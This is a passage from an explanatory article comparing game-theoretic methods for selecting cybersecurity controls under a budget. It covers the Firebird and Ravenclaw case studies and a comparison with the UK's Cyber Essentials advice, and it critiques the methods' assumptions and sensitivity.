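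The experiment also measures average damage. The 2017 paper's formula averages over all targets, and the 2018 simulations draw attacks from an assumed distribution, so the simulated attacker does not look for a target left weak by an error. Suppose damage is 14 on each of 12 targets, but a mistaken estimate leaves it at 80 on a thirteenth, where it would otherwise also be 14. The mistake raises the average only to about 19, but an attacker who finds the weak target inflicts 80.

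### Choosing from a standard catalogue

Many organisations choose their controls from a standard catalogue, such as Canada's ITSG-33, which lists about 300. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, build a game directly from such a list. Each row is a combination of controls that fits the budget and respects the dependencies between them. Each column is a pair of an asset and a security objective, such as the confidentiality of a database. The cell gives the combination's effectiveness. If two controls have effectiveness a and b, together they have

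1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is the product of failure rates again, so it too assumes independent failures.

The example is Firebird, a fictional government finance system with a budget of 15 units of effort. Input validation is compulsory, and access enforcement requires least privilege, a control that gives users only the permissions they need. Five combinations of controls are possible within the budget. The analyst rates each control as none, low, medium, high or very high, which the method codes as 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9.

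| Controls added to input validation | Cost | Database confidentiality | Database integrity | Interface confidentiality | Interface integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Information flow enforcement | 9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Least privilege | 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Least privilege, access enforcement | 14 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.968 |
| Least privilege, information flow enforcement | 12 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 0.872 |

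In the last row, for example, the three controls have high, low and low ratings for interface integrity, which gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.872.

Léveillé and Jaskolka call this a zero-sum game but do not solve for an equilibrium. The analyst guesses which objectives the attacker will pursue, adds up each row's effectiveness for those objectives and picks the row with the highest total. If rows tie, the analyst compares them on the attacker's next priority. This method selects the last row in three of the paper's four scenarios.

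One of those wins is narrow. When the analyst expects the attacker to pursue every objective equally, the last row scores 3.647 and the row above it scores 3.643. Coding "low" as 0.18 instead of 0.2 would reverse the order. The paper mentions a sensitivity analysis in which the ratings' values did not affect the results, but gives no details.

A defender who preferred not to guess could choose the row with the best worst case. A purchased set usually stays in place, so a single row is more suitable than a mixture. Access enforcement is the best choice by this rule, because its lowest value is 0.875, compared with 0.872 for the last row. This treats all columns as equally important. If a breach of the database did more than 1.28 times as much damage as a breach of the interface, the last row would be the better choice. The method accounts for an asset's value only through the analyst's guess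 about what the attacker wants.

### A case with 39 optional controls

In their 2026 article, Léveillé and Jaskolka apply the method to Ravenclaw, a fictional military system of sensors, drones and analysts' computers. It has seven assets and 47 relevant controls, eight of them compulsory. Buying all 47 would cost $1.96 million, but the budget is $950,000. The 39 optional controls allow 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion, before the analyst rules any out. Léveillé and Jaskolka's software avoids listing them all by first solving a knapsack problem to find promising candidates.

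In the first scenario, the analyst expects attacks on the two user interfaces, then the processing system, then the database. The software took 11 seconds to find the best set, which costs $940,000 and includes 22 optional controls. In the second scenario, the attacker targets the integrity and availability of five assets, including the sensors and drones. The best set for this scenario depends on an uncertain rating, but the two possible sets differ by only one control.

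The software handles uncertain ratings by solving the game again for every combination of possible values. The second scenario had eight combinations and took almost 17 minutes. Ten uncertain ratings with two values each would give 1,024 combinations, which would take about 36 hours at the same speed. Even with no uncertain ratings, the reported practical limit is about 50 optional controls, which take around an hour.

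In the first scenario, a wrong guess could also leave the sensors poorly protected. The chosen set contains no physical protection and, by the paper's ratings, would be only 20% effective in keeping the sensors available, while another affordable set would be 92% effective. An attacker who learned which set the army had bought would have good reason to target the sensors.

The combination rule also produces some implausibly high figures. One set protects sensor integrity with an effectiveness of 0.99999, because fourteen of its controls contribute and the rule multiplies their failure rates. If a few of those controls share a weakness, the true effectiveness could be far lower.

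### What each method asks of its user

Both methods need a budget, a price for each control and many effectiveness ratings. Their other inputs differ.

| Input | Two-stage method | Catalogue method |
|---|---|---|
| How strictly to apply a control | Several levels, each with its own ratings and price | Control is either used or not |
| Harm from the control itself | Indirect cost of each level | None |
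| Value of assets | Impact of an attack at each depth | None |
| Links between controls | None | Which controls require others |
| Attacker | Threat score for each vulnerability | Ordered guess at the attacker's objectives |

For Ravenclaw, the analyst has to fill in 47 × 21 = 987 ratings, though many are "none". A two-stage model with 27 controls, five levels and 36 attacks could need 4,860 ratings. Panaousis and colleagues reduce the work by taking ratings from published lists of vulnerabilities and controls. The manager supplies only weights for three kinds of damage, three kinds of indirect cost and two kinds of threat. Each group of weights adds up to 1, so the manager only has to choose five of the eight. However, the published ratings may not fit the manager's own network.

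### Comparison with Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, recommends firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and patching. Fielder and colleagues compare the controls their method chooses with this advice in a case with 36 attacks and 27 controls, seven of which correspond to Cyber Essentials.

| Budget | Cyber Essentials controls chosen | Other controls chosen |
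|---|---|---|
| 3 | Patching, network firewall, malware protection, secure configuration | Incident response policy |
| 8 | The same four, web application firewall, account management | Inventory of equipment, intrusion detection |
| 16 | The same six | Inventory of equipment, intrusion prevention, yearly staff training |

A budget of 3 would cover all five kinds of protection at the lowest level, but the method leaves out user access control and applies patching and the network firewall more strictly. With a budget of 16, it leaves some of the money unspent because the indirect costs of further controls outweigh their benefits. With indirect costs cut to a tenth, the method adds several controls, including whitelisting, which allows only approved programs or websites. Other government advice recommends whitelisting, so whether the method's selection matches that advice depends on how much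 disruption the organisation will accept.

At the lowest budget, the method's advice differs slightly from the government's, although the article's abstract describes the two as the same. The overlap is still too large to be a coincidence, because five controls picked at random from the 27 would include at least four from Cyber Essentials less than 1% of the time.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the advice is right. The authors set the effectiveness ratings themselves, and under those ratings patching, malware protection, firewalls and secure configuration together cover every attack in the case to some degree. If the authors and the government relied on the same professional opinion, their recommendations would match even if that opinion were wrong. Fielder and colleagues leave for future work a comparison with expert judgement in a realistic case. Léveillé and Jaskolka support their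 choices by explaining why each set makes sense against the assumed attacker.
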